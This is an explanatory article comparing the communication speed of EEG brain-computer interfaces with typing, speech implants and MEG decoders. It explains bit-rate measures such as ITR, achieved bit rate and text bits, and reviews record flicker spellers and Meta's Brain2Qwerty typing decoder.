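# How fast EEG interfaces are compared with typing, speech and brain implants

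## What is being compared and how speed is measured

A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns measured brain activity into commands, text or speech. Researchers build most of them for people who cannot type or talk, for example because of a stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. One common kind uses electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain voltages through electrodes on the scalp and needs no surgery. Other kinds require an operation to place electrodes on or in the brain. Speed is one of the things patients have to weigh against the risks of that operation. It also matters to a more speculative hope that healthy people with fast enough interfaces could keep pace with AI.

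The published speeds look odd when taken at face value. *High-Density EEG Enables the Fastest Visual Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Ming, Pei et al., 2025) reported a record for EEG of 473 bits a minute, or 7.9 bits a second, averaged over ten volunteers in the laboratory. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives a rate of only 1.5 bits a second for a well-known implant that decodes attempted handwriting. Yet that implant produced 90 characters a minute, while the EEG volunteers made between 75 and 86 selections a minute. The computer also showed the volunteers each target beforehand, and their selections appeared on screen as a string of number labels.

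The mismatch is plainer in an experiment with actual spelling. In *Estimating and approaching maximum information rate of noninvasive visual brain-computer interface* (Shi, Miao and colleagues, 2023), eight volunteers typed the phrase "faster than ever" with an EEG speller, which lets the user pick characters one at a time from a set on a screen. They averaged 3.7 bits a second, more than twice the figure for the handwriting implant, but typed only about 46 characters a minute, roughly half the implant's rate. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but "bit" stands for a different quantity in each figure, and this difference causes most of the confusion about the speed of brain interfaces.

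### What the sensors pick up

A person can send choices to a computer through the hands and voice, through sensors outside the head, or through electrodes in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The hands and voice are the baseline, since any interface for healthy users has to compete with a keyboard and a microphone. Handwriting and speech implants use part of the same pathway, because they decode the brain's attempts to move the hand or mouth before the signals reach the muscles.

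EEG electrodes record the voltages that large populations of neurons produce at the scalp when they fire in synchrony. The signal is coarse. Ming and colleagues note that the electrodes of a standard cap sit about three centimetres apart, while a basic functional unit of the visual cortex covers about one square millimetre. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) uses a large shielded machine to record the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. The scalp weakens these fields less than it weakens the voltages, and when Shi and colleagues recorded EEG and MEG simultaneously from five people, the MEG signal was clearer against the noise. Surface electrodes under the skull record the summed voltages of the neurons beneath them.

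Intracortical electrodes go into the brain tissue and record the firing of individual neurons or small groups of them. *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* (Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues, 2017) describes typical implants. Each array carries 96 silicon electrodes, 1 to 1.5 millimetres long, on a 4-by-4-millimetre square. Surgeons placed the arrays in the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand and arm. Software detected the brief voltage spikes that neurons emit when they fire, and converted the pattern of spikes across the electrodes into cursor movements.

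In the fastest EEG spellers, by contrast, each target on the screen flickers with its own rhythm. The user looks at one target, and the computer identifies it from the response of the visual cortex. The brain signal is therefore a reaction to the screen, which matters for deciding whose information the device is measuring.

### Bits, entropy and the information transfer rate

In the game of Twenty Questions, a yes-or-no answer gives the most information, one bit, when yes and no are equally likely. Twenty such answers can identify one item among 2^20, or about a million. Picking one of N equally likely targets takes log2 N bits, which is 3 bits for 8 targets and 5.32 bits for 40.

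If some possibilities are more likely than others, a clever questioner needs fewer questions on average. Entropy measures that average. It is the sum of p × log2(1/p) over all the possibilities, where p is the probability of each. If a device picks the right target nine times in ten, the question "was it right?" has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because the answer is usually yes.

Errors destroy part of the information in a selection. To find out how much survives, one takes the entropy of the device's output and subtracts the entropy that remains in the output for someone who already knows which target the user meant. The difference is the mutual information between intention and output. Arslan and Sinha (2023), in *Information Transfer Rate in BCIs*, show how the standard formula of the field follows from it:

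B = log2 N + P log2 P + (1 − P) log2((1 − P)/(N − 1))

Here B is the number of bits per selection, N is the number of targets, and P is the accuracy, the probability that the device selects the target the user intended. The fraction (1 − P)/(N − 1) is the probability that it selects any particular wrong target. The first term is the information in a perfect selection. The other two are negative and subtract the information lost to errors. Multiplying B by 60/T, where T is the time per selection in seconds, gives the information transfer rate (ITR) in bits per minute.

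Suppose a speller has 40 targets, selects the right one 90% of the time and makes one selection a second. A perfect selection would carry 5.32 bits. The two error terms, −0.14 and −0.86, reduce this to 4.32 bits per selection, or 259 bits a minute. About 0.47 bits of the loss comes from uncertainty about whether the selection was right. The other 0.53 bits comes from uncertainty about which of the 39 other targets the user intended in the 10% of cases where it was wrong.

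The formula holds exactly only if the user is equally likely to want any target, each selection is independent of earlier ones, accuracy is the same for every target and constant over time, and errors are spread evenly across the wrong targets.

The ITR also depends heavily on T. The user of a flickering speller has to move their eyes from one target to the next, and during that time the device receives no information about the user's choice. Ming and colleagues therefore publish an "actual" ITR, which includes half a second for the eye movement and cue, and a "theoretical" one, which leaves it out. One volunteer scored 9.2 bits a second by the first measure and 27.6 by the second, so an ITR in a headline is hard to interpret without knowing which one it is.

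Many older studies do not report speed. In *Performance assessment in brain-computer interface-based augmentative and alternative communication*, Thompson, Blain-Moraes and Huggins (2013) reviewed 72 articles on communication BCIs published between 2005 and early 2012 and found twelve combinations of measures. In 38 of the articles, the only measure was accuracy, which does not account for time.

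### Charging for mistakes

ITR gives a speller credit for the information left in its output after errors, but it does not require anyone to put the errors right. Someone who writes a message usually has to. Researchers who work with cursor implants therefore often report a stricter figure, the achieved bit rate:

achieved bit rate = log2(N − 1) × max(S − 2E, 0) / t

S is the number of selections made in t seconds, and E is the number of wrong ones. Subtracting E once leaves the number of correct selections. Subtracting it again accounts for the extra correct selection needed to undo each mistake, as with the backspace key on a keyboard. The formula uses N − 1 because one target is in effect set aside as that key, and the "max" keeps the score from falling below zero.

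In the worked example, the speller makes 0.9 correct and 0.1 wrong selections a second, which leaves 0.8 net correct ones. Each is worth log2 39, or 5.29 bits, so the speller achieves about 4.2 bits a second. The ITR was 4.3, so the two formulas give nearly the same result at 90% accuracy.

The difference between information transfer rate (ITR) and achieved bit rate matters more as accuracy falls. A 40-target speller that is right half the time has an ITR of 1.7 bits per selection, but its achieved bit rate is zero because the user would spend every correct selection undoing a wrong one. If shortening each selection from 1 second to 0.7 lowers the speller's accuracy from 90% to 75%, the ITR rises from 4.3 to 4.6 bits a second while the achieved bit rate falls from 4.2 to 3.8, so an engineer who relied on the ITR would choose the worse speller.

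There is some evidence that this also happens in practice. Jiménez and Rodríguez (2026), in *A Methodological Framework for Explicit Control of the Speed–Accuracy Trade-off*, analysed recordings from 63 people who had used EEG interfaces that flash their options in turn, and found that the ITR systematically favours speed over accuracy. Thompson and colleagues compared several measures with what people actually typed, using data from an experiment in which 22 people, nine of them with ALS, copied sentences with an EEG speller and corrected their own mistakes. The ITR overstated the speed of the corrected text, particularly for users with low accuracy.

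EEG researchers have a counterpart to the achieved bit rate, called the practical bit rate, which also counts two extra selections for every error. However, *Which Metric Reflects the Spelling Rate Accuracy* (Bekhelifi and Mebtouche, 2026) reports that researchers still most commonly use the older measure, ITR, to assess a BCI in live operation.

### From selections to text

Both formulas treat a selection as a choice among equally likely targets, but the letters in a sentence are not equally likely. In English a "u" almost always follows a "q", so the "u" adds almost no information. Given the letters before it, a character of ordinary English carries only about 1 bit on average, an estimate that goes back to Claude Shannon. Text bits use this measure, counting about 1 bit per character of text produced.

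Zheng and Meister use text bits for typing. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute (wpm). In typing research a "word" is conventionally five characters, so this is ten characters a second, or 10 bits a second at one bit per character. Text bits per second are therefore words per minute divided by twelve. Zheng and Meister add that expert typists slow down sharply when typing random characters, which suggests that typists, too, exploit the predictability of the language.

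The handwriting implant's 1.5 bits a second comes from 90 characters a minute at 1 bit each. By the same measure, the volunteers who typed "faster than ever" produced just under 0.8 text bits a second, about half the implant's rate. According to *An EEG dataset for handwriting imagery decoding of Chinese character strokes*, the handwriting decoder chose among 26 letters and 5 other symbols. If each character were instead counted as a free choice among 31 targets, and errors were ignored, 90 characters a minute would come to 7.4 bits a second.

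The two kinds of bit give different speeds even for the same person. The fastest participant in Pandarinath and colleagues' study, a man with a spinal cord injury, averaged 3.7 bits a second when he selected randomly lit squares in a 6 × 6 grid. When he copied sentences with the same implant, he averaged 39 correct characters a minute, which is 7.8 wpm or 0.65 text bits a second. Both figures are correct, but comparing them directly is misleading. The first measures how much information the interface could carry if every selection were unpredictable, as in a random password, while the second measures how much a reader gets from the message.

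Software can raise a speller's words per minute with no change in the brain signal or the decoder. If the speller offers whole predicted words, for example, a single selection may yield six or seven characters. Thompson and colleagues recommend that researchers report both the decoder's output and the text produced with such help. Pandarinath and colleagues left out word prediction so that their figures would reflect the implant's performance.

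Errors in the text are usually measured by the word or character error rate, which is the number of substitutions, insertions and deletions in the decoded text divided by the number of words or characters the user intended. How good a 10% error rate is depends on how many words the decoder has to choose from. In *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, a man with ALS reached 99.6% accuracy on his first day with a speech implant, using a 50-word vocabulary. The next day, with 125,000 words, he reached 90.2%.

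To calculate an error rate, researchers must know what the user meant to say, so they normally ask the user to copy a given text. In free conversation they can only ask the user afterwards. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* covers nearly two years of one participant's use of a speech implant at home. He averaged 56 wpm in daily use and labelled 92% of his sentences as at least mostly correct. When he read words from a screen, the researchers scored more than 99% of the words as correct. This does not contradict the 92%, which is his own rating of whole sentences.

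Copying text tends to be faster than composing it, though how much faster is less clear. In a study by Pandarinath and colleagues, a woman with ALS copied sentences at 28.6 correct characters a minute while trying to keep her hand still. Under the same instruction, she answered questions in her own words at 24.4, about 15% slower, but this is only one person's result.

### Raw data, device capacity and user throughput

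Three other quantities are also called speed or "bandwidth", and they differ by many orders of magnitude. The raw data rate is how much data the sensors deliver per second. Device capacity is the rate at which the recording hardware and decoder can distinguish brain states, regardless of who or what causes them. User throughput is the rate at which a person transmits intended choices.

The raw data rate is the easiest figure to quote and the least informative. The man who averaged 3.7 bits a second had two 96-electrode arrays, and the system sampled each electrode 30,000 times a second. That is 5.8 million samples a second, or about 1.5 million for every bit he sent. Ming and colleagues recorded from 66 electrodes at 1,000 samples a second, a little over one hundredth as much data, and report about twice as many bits a second. Most of what an electrode records is noise or activity unrelated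 to the message. Adding electrodes can help the decoder, but communication speed does not rise in proportion to the amount of data recorded.

Device capacity is harder to establish. Shi and colleagues estimated it for the path from the eye through the visual cortex to EEG electrodes. They showed ten people 160 patterns of random flicker, repeating each pattern many times. They treated the average response to a pattern as signal and the variation between repetitions as noise. They then calculated the information rate by adding up log2(1 + SNR(f)) over all frequencies, where SNR(f) is the ratio of signal to noise at frequency f. The result was about 63 bits a second, give or take 20. A more conservative estimate, based only on the part of the flicker that a linear model could reconstruct from the EEG, was 25 bits a second.

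These figures depend on assumptions about the noise, and according to the paper, other kinds of image might reach capacities that flicker does not. More importantly, the flicker on the screen caused the brain states that the electrodes picked up, and the participants only had to look. A capacity of 63 bits a second therefore means that the equipment could tell a great many flicker patterns apart in a second, even if the participant had no message to send.

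A cued test comes closer to user throughput, because the user has to act for each selection, but the computer still chooses the target. In Shi and colleagues' free test, the experimenters supplied the phrase, but the volunteers had to find each letter themselves. The same eight people averaged 366 bits a minute with cues and 223 without, with 95% accuracy in both tests. The rate fell because the experimenters had lengthened the pause between flickers from half a second to one second to give the volunteers time to find the next character.

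## How fast EEG spellers are

When a person looks at a light that flickers ten times a second, neurons in the visual cortex fire in step with it, and electrodes at the back of the head pick up a rhythm of ten cycles a second. Researchers call this rhythm a steady-state visual evoked potential (SSVEP). The spellers that set speed records in the past decade use it to identify which flickering key the user is looking at.

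### How a flickering keyboard works

A fast EEG speller has to tell dozens of keys apart in a fraction of a second, which is difficult. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *High-speed spelling with a noninvasive brain-computer interface*, used a 40-key scheme that later record studies kept. The keys flicker at frequencies from 8 to 15.8 cycles a second (hertz), in steps of 0.2. These frequencies are easy to separate in a long recording, but in 0.3 seconds a key at 8 hertz completes 2.4 cycles and its neighbour at 8.2 hertz completes 2.46, which is almost the same signal. Each key therefore also starts 0.35π (63 degrees) further into its cycle than the one before, so that neighbours differ from the first instant. Ming and colleagues reported that an earlier 45-key speller, which relied on frequency alone, reached 105 bits a minute.

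The computer first has to learn how a particular user's EEG responds to each key. During calibration, it highlights the keys one at a time, and the user looks at each one many times. Averaging the recordings for a key cancels most of the brain activity unrelated to the flicker and leaves a template, the user's typical response to that key. The software also calculates weights for combining the electrode signals, chosen to make responses to the same key similar and responses to different keys distinct.

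In Ming and colleagues' live test, all the keys flickered together for 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. The software ignored the first 0.14 seconds after the flicker began, because the visual signal takes about that long to reach the cortex. It split the EEG that followed into five overlapping frequency bands, since the brain also responds at multiples of the flicker frequency. In each band, it correlated the new recording with every template. It squared the correlations, added them up for each target with more weight on the lower bands, and selected the target with the highest total.

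The duration of the flicker can vary. *Optimizing SSVEP-Based BCI System towards Practical High-Speed Spelling* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a speller that evaluates the signal after 0.2 seconds and then every 20 milliseconds, and stops the flicker as soon as one key is likely enough. If no key passes the threshold within a second, it types nothing. With cues, the flicker lasted a quarter of a second on average.

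Calibration for this speller took about 14 minutes. Ming and colleagues needed far more data. Their volunteers first completed 3,600 one-second trials, an hour excluding breaks, so that the researchers could find the best arrangement of targets for each person. Those who took part in the live test came back on another day for further calibration.

### Why flashes and imagined movements are slower

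An older kind of speller uses the P300, a brain wave that follows a rare event the person is waiting for. In the version that Farwell and Donchin published in 1988, the rows and columns of a 6 × 6 grid of letters and commands light up in random order while the user attends to one letter. *Brain-computer interface* (2026), a review for clinicians, explains that a P300 appears whenever the row or column with that letter lights up, so the letter is the one where that row and column cross.

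The computer has to wait until every row and column has flashed. A single P300 is also small compared with the rest of the EEG, so the computer usually averages over several rounds. In a BCI competition dataset described in *SpellerSSL* (2025), a round of twelve flashes takes 2.1 seconds, and a pause of 2.5 seconds separates the characters. With five rounds, each character takes 13 seconds, which comes to 24 bits a minute even without mistakes. Flicker spellers should generally be faster, according to the review *Brain–Computer Interface Spellers*, because they have no fixed number of rounds.

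Measured rates are consistent with this arithmetic. *Current Status, Challenges, and Possible Solutions of EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interface* reports that the 1988 speller reached 12 bits a minute. *XR-integrated brain-computer interfaces for augmentative and alternative communication* (2026) describes an experiment in which healthy people reached 15.5 bits a minute with three rounds of flashes, at 94% accuracy. With a single round they reached 32 bits a minute, but 36% of their selections were wrong.

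Some P300 spellers are much faster. In a 2016 study by Townsend and Platsko, healthy users reached 1.73 bits a second, or 104 a minute, in a free spelling task. More ordinary designs reach roughly 10 to 30 bits a minute.

Interfaces based on imagined movement don't need flashing. When people imagine moving a hand or a foot, the rhythms over their motor cortex change, and the computer can tell a few of these changes apart. The Hex-o-spell, for example, shows six hexagons around a pointer. Imagining a right-hand movement turns the pointer, and imagining a foot movement stops it and selects the hexagon it points to. Each hexagon holds several letters, so the user has to make a second selection to choose one letter.

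These interfaces are slow because they can distinguish only a few imagined movements. A choice between two movements carries at most one bit, and the user needs a few seconds to make it. One choice every four seconds at 90% accuracy gives 8 bits a minute. Typical rates are about 4 to 17 bits a minute.

### The records

Chen and colleagues reported rates of up to 5.32 bits a second, and AsianScientist put the speed at up to 60 characters, or about 12 words, a minute. Both figures describe the same error-free performance, because a correct choice among 40 keys carries 5.32 bits and 60 characters a minute is one choice a second. Each choice took half a second of flicker and half a second for everything else. The average rate was lower, at about 267 bits a minute, or 4.5 a second.

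In *Enhancing Detection of SSVEPs for a High-Speed Brain Speller* (2018), Nakanishi and colleagues raised the average to 325 bits a minute in a cued test. They used a new method to weight the electrodes so that their combined output was as consistent as possible from trial to trial. This let them cut the flicker to 0.3 seconds. With another half second for the eyes to move, each selection took 0.8 seconds, and just under 90% were right.

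Ming and colleagues thought 0.8 seconds was already close to the limit of how fast people can control their gaze, so they tried to get more information out of each selection. They put up to five small crosses in each of the 40 flickering squares, one in the centre and four around it. When the user looks at the left cross, most of the square falls in the right half of the visual field, so a different patch of visual cortex responds than when the user looks at the right cross. The signal's frequency and phase identify the square, and its distribution over the scalp identifies the cross. With five crosses per square, a screen of the same size holds 200 targets.

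The researchers used a 256-electrode cap and recorded from the 66 electrodes at the back of the head to pick up such fine differences. In an offline analysis of recordings from 15 people, each with their own best set of targets, the 66 electrodes gave 485 bits a minute, compared with 376 for the nine electrodes that most such studies use.

The record was set with fewer than the full 200 targets, which were too hard to decode. With 200 targets and 0.2 seconds of EEG, accuracy fell to 73%. The best average was 416 bits a minute with 200 targets and 471 with 80. A perfect choice carries 7.6 bits with 200 targets and 6.3 with 80, but the extra errors outweighed that gain. In the live test, each of the ten volunteers therefore had between 80 and 160 targets. Individual results ranged from 425 to 551 bits a minute, with an average of 473.

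Other spellers with large sets of targets have been slower. *Recent applications of EEG-based brain-computer-interface in the medical field* (2025) mentions one with 216 commands and another with 120 targets that averaged 266 bits a minute.

Several studies from 2026 had aims other than raw speed. Because strong flicker tires the eyes, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried a sequence of text that changes at a regular rhythm instead (*Text Sequence Stimulation for High-Speed and Comfortable SSVEP-BCI*). With 14 participants, they reached 235 bits a minute, about half the record. *SASLO* (2026) tested a six-target flicker interface outdoors, on an augmented-reality display that lays the targets over the user's surroundings. The interface reached 36 bits a minute at best, with three seconds of flicker per selection, and the scene's brightness strongly affected the result.

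### The estimated maximum

Shi and colleagues estimated that random flicker at frequencies between 1 and 30 hertz could convey at most 63 bits a second, or 25 by their more conservative method. The record is 7.9 bits a second, but this gap overstates the room for improvement, because the estimate counts only the time during which the keys flicker, while the record also includes the time for the eyes to move.

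"Theoretical" rates are a fairer comparison because they also leave out eye movements. By that measure, the decoders are already near the estimate. Shi and colleagues reasoned that the standard keyboard leaves most of the usable frequencies unused, because its keys flicker only between 8 and 15.8 hertz. They compared it with a keyboard of 40 random flicker patterns in 20 healthy people. From a tenth of a second of EEG, the decoder identified the right key 83% of the time with the random patterns and 73% with the standard ones. The best theoretical rates averaged 38 bits a second with the random patterns and 31 with the standard ones, and one person reached 50.

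Ming and colleagues then used the denser cap and ordinary flicker to get a theoretical rate of 61 bits a second with 40 targets, far above the conservative estimate and about equal to the higher one. The figure of 63 bits a second is therefore best read as an estimate for a particular stimulus and set of electrodes. The capacity estimates do seem to reflect real differences between people, though, because in Shi and colleagues' data those with a higher estimated capacity also had higher decoded rates, with a correlation of 0.86 for the random patterns.

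Nobody can type at these speeds. Ming and colleagues calculated 61 bits a second from 0.04-second slices of EEG, cut from trials in which the keys flickered for half a second. Each slice yields 2.4 bits, so adding half a second for the eyes to find the next target lowers the rate to 4.5 bits a second, well below the record. The longer flicker in the live test was the better choice because it gathered more information for each time-consuming eye movement.

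Eye movement also limits how much faster a better decoder could make these spellers. Even if the computer identified one of 80 targets instantly and without error, a user who needed half a second between selections could send at most 12.6 bits a second, only 60% above the present record.

### What happens outside the record test

The drop from cued to free spelling in Shi and colleagues' experiment was no exception. Two earlier studies also measured both and found similar or larger drops:

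| Study | Cued, bits a minute | Free spelling, bits a minute | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakanishi and colleagues, 2018 | 325 | 199 | 39% |
| Tang and colleagues, 2020 | 330 | 171 | 48% |
| Shi and colleagues, 2023 | 366 | 223 | 39% |

These figures are averages over healthy volunteers. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the longer pause accounts for almost all of the loss, since the theoretical rate, which excludes the pause, was 17.0 bits per second with cues and 16.9 without.

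After a practice round, Tang and colleagues let their 12 volunteers choose the length of the pause. Most chose one second instead of half a second, even though the keys were arranged like an ordinary keyboard. Accuracy also fell, from 87.5% of selections in the cued test to about 80% in free spelling.

The volunteers had to type "TIANJIN UNIVERSITY 1895" twice and delete any wrong characters. The paper gives their average speed as 38.2 characters a minute, with a peak of 47.1. The average counts every correct selection, including backspaces, so the finished text grew more slowly. If each volunteer typed exactly the 46 characters in two copies of the phrase, the numbers of trials in the paper imply an average of about 29 characters of finished text a minute. Composing a message would probably have been slower than copying a set phrase.

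Offline results also tend to overstate live speed, because researchers analysing a recording can cut it to whatever length gives the best score, whereas a live user must keep up with the keyboard's actual rhythm. Shi and colleagues' random patterns scored 38 bits a second offline but only 17 in the live cued test, where seven of the eight volunteers had 0.3 seconds of flicker per selection. The loss can be much smaller if researchers tune the live system to each person. Ming and colleagues' average fell only from 485 to 473 bits a minute, although four of the ten live users needed more than the 0.2 seconds of flicker that had worked best offline.

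Ming and colleagues tested healthy people aged 23 to 34, who sat in front of a monitor with their heads on a chin rest. Tang and colleagues' volunteers were between 20 and 26. We can infer little from either study about how fast a person with advanced ALS would be.

The evidence from patients mostly concerns the slower P300 spellers. In the headset experiment mentioned above, one participant with ALS spelled without errors in one session, at 10 bits a minute. This is limited evidence, but other patients have found such speeds useful. The review for clinicians describes a trial in which people with ALS who could no longer speak used P300 spellers at home for over a year, and patients and caregivers reported that the benefits outweighed the burden.

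People may not use a faster speller for hours if it is uncomfortable. In *Beyond Flickering* (2026), volunteers tried four kinds of stimulus in a live test. Flicker that follows a coded sequence gave 36 bits a minute and ordinary flicker gave 28, while two kinds of moving pattern gave 20 and 10. Ordinary flicker got the worst score for visual discomfort, and the moving pattern that gave 10 bits a minute got the best overall rating. The differences in ratings were small compared with the disagreement between participants, so they are only weak evidence that people might trade speed for comfort.

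### Reading the eyes through the brain

A flicker speller mainly detects where its user is looking. The clearest example is the record study, in which the EEG served as a rather precise eye tracker. The volunteer had to look straight at a cross to select it, and the outer crosses in each flickering square were only about 0.8 degrees of visual angle from the centre.

A camera can measure gaze direction directly, without an electrode cap, a flickering screen or an hour of trials to find the best targets. Users of both systems have to move their eyes from key to key, so the flicker speller has no advantage there. Once the eyes reach a key, the flicker speller needs only 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to register a choice, while an eye tracker needs some way to tell a deliberate choice from a passing glance, such as a minimum time on the key. But the flicker speller has a similar problem, because it makes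 one selection after another and may type whatever the user happens to be looking at while they stop to think.

Direct comparisons in the same device are rare. The 2026 review of headset interfaces describes a wearable communication aid that people could operate by gaze or by brain signals. By gaze, they made 8.55 selections a minute with 93% accuracy. With the brain interface, they made 1.13 a minute with 6% accuracy, close to the roughly 4% expected from guessing. This result reflects that prototype more than EEG in general, since the best flicker spellers are many times faster, but it shows that an EEG interface can fail in a setting where an eye tracker works.

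The two methods can also work together. The speller in *A Hybrid Speller Design Using Eye Tracking and SSVEP Brain–Computer Interface* has 48 keys but only six flicker frequencies. Eight keys share each frequency, and the eye tracker is used to tell them apart. The speller reached 184 bits a minute with cues and 191 in free spelling, so free spelling is not always slower than a cued test. However, Nakanishi and colleagues' speller was at least as fast in free spelling without an eye tracker.

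The case for EEG is strongest for people who can no longer control their eyes well enough to use an eye tracker. Some patients with ALS reach this stage with their minds largely intact. The fastest flicker spellers help them little because these also require a steady gaze. P300 spellers can be designed to work without eye movements, and *Current Status, Challenges, and Possible Solutions* describes one that was about as fast as the usual grid of rows and columns. These users can therefore probably expect speeds nearer to 10 or 20 bits a minute than to 473.

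Software can help users produce more text from such a slow signal. Zhang (2026), in *无需逐字拼写* ("No need to spell letter by letter"), reports on ChatBCI-Assist, a P300 speller from Rutgers University with a language model that runs on the user's own computer. The model suggests words and phrases based on the conversation and what the user has selected so far. For example, it might offer "Please pour me a glass of water" to someone who wants to say "I want water". When users had to spell out an exact text, the system was nearly twice as fast as one with ordinary dictionary prediction. It was nearly three times as fast when a phrase with the right meaning was enough, though the language model then chose part of the wording.

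## Reading typing and inner speech from outside the skull

Flicker spellers compensate for the weak EEG signal by driving the visual cortex with known rhythms. A more natural interface would read what people already do when they communicate, such as typing or talking silently to themselves, but it would have to rely on whatever signal this activity produces outside the skull.

### Why the trace is faint

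A single neuron's current is far too small for a scalp electrode to detect. A measurable voltage appears only when neurons across several square centimetres of cortex act together, so each electrode records the combined activity of many millions of cells. The skull also conducts electricity poorly, and the current spreads sideways on its way out, so neighbouring electrodes record much the same mixture.

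This summing favours slow activity. Activity across large groups of neurons can rise and fall together ten times a second, but rarely a hundred times a second, and signals that are out of step cancel out. Muscles in the forehead, jaw and neck also add voltages, often larger than the brain's. This muscle noise is worst above about 20 hertz, where the brain signal is already weak.

MEG avoids part of the problem because the skull barely distorts magnetic fields. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (Mantegna, Elvers and colleagues, 2026) puts its typical spatial precision at 5 to 10 millimetres. But like EEG, MEG measures the summed activity of large groups of neurons.

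### What the Shannon-Hartley formula says about EEG

The Shannon-Hartley formula gives the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry information without errors:

C = W log2(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second, W is the width of the usable frequency range in hertz, and S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. Suppose one scalp electrode has a usable range of 20 hertz, and the activity related to typing has a tenth of the power of everything else the electrode picks up. The capacity is then 20 × log2(1.1), or about 2.7 bits a second. If the signal and noise were equally strong, the capacity would be 20 bits a second.

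Losing the high frequencies lowers capacity because, by the formula, half the bandwidth at the same S/N means half the capacity. Better software cannot exceed that capacity, because no decoder can recover information that noise has destroyed.

The formula does not prove that EEG must be slow. The example assumes a ratio of one tenth, but the true ratio depends on what the person is doing. Shi and colleagues used the same formula to estimate 63 bits a second, which is high because flicker evokes a strong response. Several electrodes can also carry more information than one, as long as their recordings differ.

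In another respect, the formula gives too high a figure, because a channel reaches its capacity only if the sender can choose signals that are easy to tell apart. Designers of flicker keyboards do something like this when they give each key its own frequency and phase, but a typist cannot adjust the brain activity behind an "e" to make it easier to distinguish from the activity behind an "r". Only experiments can show how much of the capacity ordinary behaviour uses.

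### Brain2Qwerty

A team led by researchers at Meta ran such an experiment with a decoder called Brain2Qwerty (Lévy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Brain-to-Text Decoding*). They recorded 35 healthy volunteers in Spain, all skilled typists, for a little under an hour per session. Twenty typed during EEG and twenty during MEG, with five doing both. Each sentence appeared on a screen one word at a time. After a 1.5-second pause, the volunteer typed it from memory, without seeing the letters or correcting mistakes. During typing, the screen showed only a small square that rotated slightly with each keystroke, so that eye movements would not reveal the text.

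The decoder worked in three stages. It used the signal from 0.2 seconds before each key press to 0.3 seconds after. First, a neural network used patterns across sensors and time to choose among 29 classes of key. Second, another network, a transformer, revised these predictions using the other keystrokes in the sentence. Third, a language model trained on the Spanish Wikipedia gave more weight to likely sequences of letters. The researchers tested the decoder on new sentences from the same people whose data had trained it.

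With MEG, the average character error rate was 32%, and participants' averages ranged from 19% to 45%. With EEG, the average was 67%, and the best participant had 61%. The version later published in *Nature Neuroscience* has slightly lower averages, 29% for MEG and 65% for EEG.

At its best, the MEG decoder could correct a volunteer's typing errors. When one volunteer typed "EK BENEFUCUI SYOERA KIS RUESGIS", it produced the intended sentence, "El beneficio supera los riesgos" ("The benefit outweighs the risks"). The EEG decoder rarely produced comprehensible text. In one of its better attempts, it turned a sentence about a processor executing an instruction into "LAS CORRIDA PERITA LA INSTRUCCION", in which only the last two words are right.

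In a simpler analysis, a linear classifier using a single moment of signal distinguished left-hand from right-hand keystrokes 74% of the time with MEG and 64% with EEG. The brain areas for the two hands are on opposite sides, so even a blurred signal can separate them. The areas for the fingers of one hand are close together, which makes individual keys harder to identify. The classifier identified the correct key 22% of the time with MEG and 16% with EEG, compared with 14% for always guessing the most common character.

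A better decoder helped EEG much less than MEG. Compared with EEGNet, an older neural network, Brain2Qwerty cut the character error rate by a factor of 2.25 with MEG but only 1.14 with EEG. This suggests that the EEG recordings contained little more information that a better decoder could use. The comparison is imperfect because the MEG machine had 306 sensors and the EEG cap had 61, and most volunteers used only one of the two devices.

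The decoder also knew when each key press happened, so it might have guessed letters from the typing rhythm. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) describes a test that replaced the MEG data with artificial signals that had the same timing. Accuracy, averaged equally over all characters, fell from 35% to 7%, with chance at about 3%, so rhythm explains very little of the result.

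### What the errors mean for usable speed

The volunteers typed 152 characters a minute, or about 30 wpm, but this was the speed of their fingers on a keyboard. To estimate a usable speed, one can count two extra selections for every error, as the achieved bit rate does. With MEG, that would leave 36% of the 152 characters, or 55 characters a minute (11 wpm). With EEG it would leave nothing, because more than half the characters were wrong.

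Even the 11 wpm figure is hypothetical, because the volunteers could not correct the decoder's output and the software could not run live. It needed the whole sentence and the time of every keystroke.

The ITR would make these results look much better. With 29 equally likely symbols, it comes to about 6 bits a second for MEG and 1.8 for EEG. But at one bit per character, the typed sentences contained only about 2.5 bits a second. The ITR treats letters as equally likely, and here it also attributes to the brain signal accuracy that came from the language model.

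The volunteers were also actually moving their fingers, and the decoder depended on that movement. When it was wrong, it tended to choose a key near the correct one, which suggests it was using signals from the brain's control of movement rather than its knowledge of the words. The linear classifier was most accurate 40 milliseconds after the key press, so some of the signal may have come from feeling the finger hit the key.

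People who can type can use a keyboard, which registers every keystroke without a scanner. For patients unable to move their fingers, Mantegna and colleagues see "currently no clear path" to using a typing decoder. The obvious next step is to test attempted typing. Implant recordings show that the motor cortex stays active when paralysed people try to move, but it is unknown whether enough of that activity reaches sensors outside the head.

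### The successor

In June 2026 the team presented a second version in *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Levy and colleagues, 2026). They recorded nine people with MEG for ten hours each while they typed a total of 22,000 sentences. The average word error rate was 39%. According to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*, the best participant reached 22%, with 28% of sentences entirely correct. These word error rates are not directly comparable with the first version's character error rates.

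The new decoder no longer needs the time of each keystroke, which removes one obstacle to live use. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) calls the system "capable of real-time sentence decoding", but the news site The Decoder reports that it does not yet work in real time. If a live version kept this accuracy for someone typing at 30 wpm, about 18 words a minute would be right and 12 wrong, and the reader would have to work out which words were wrong.

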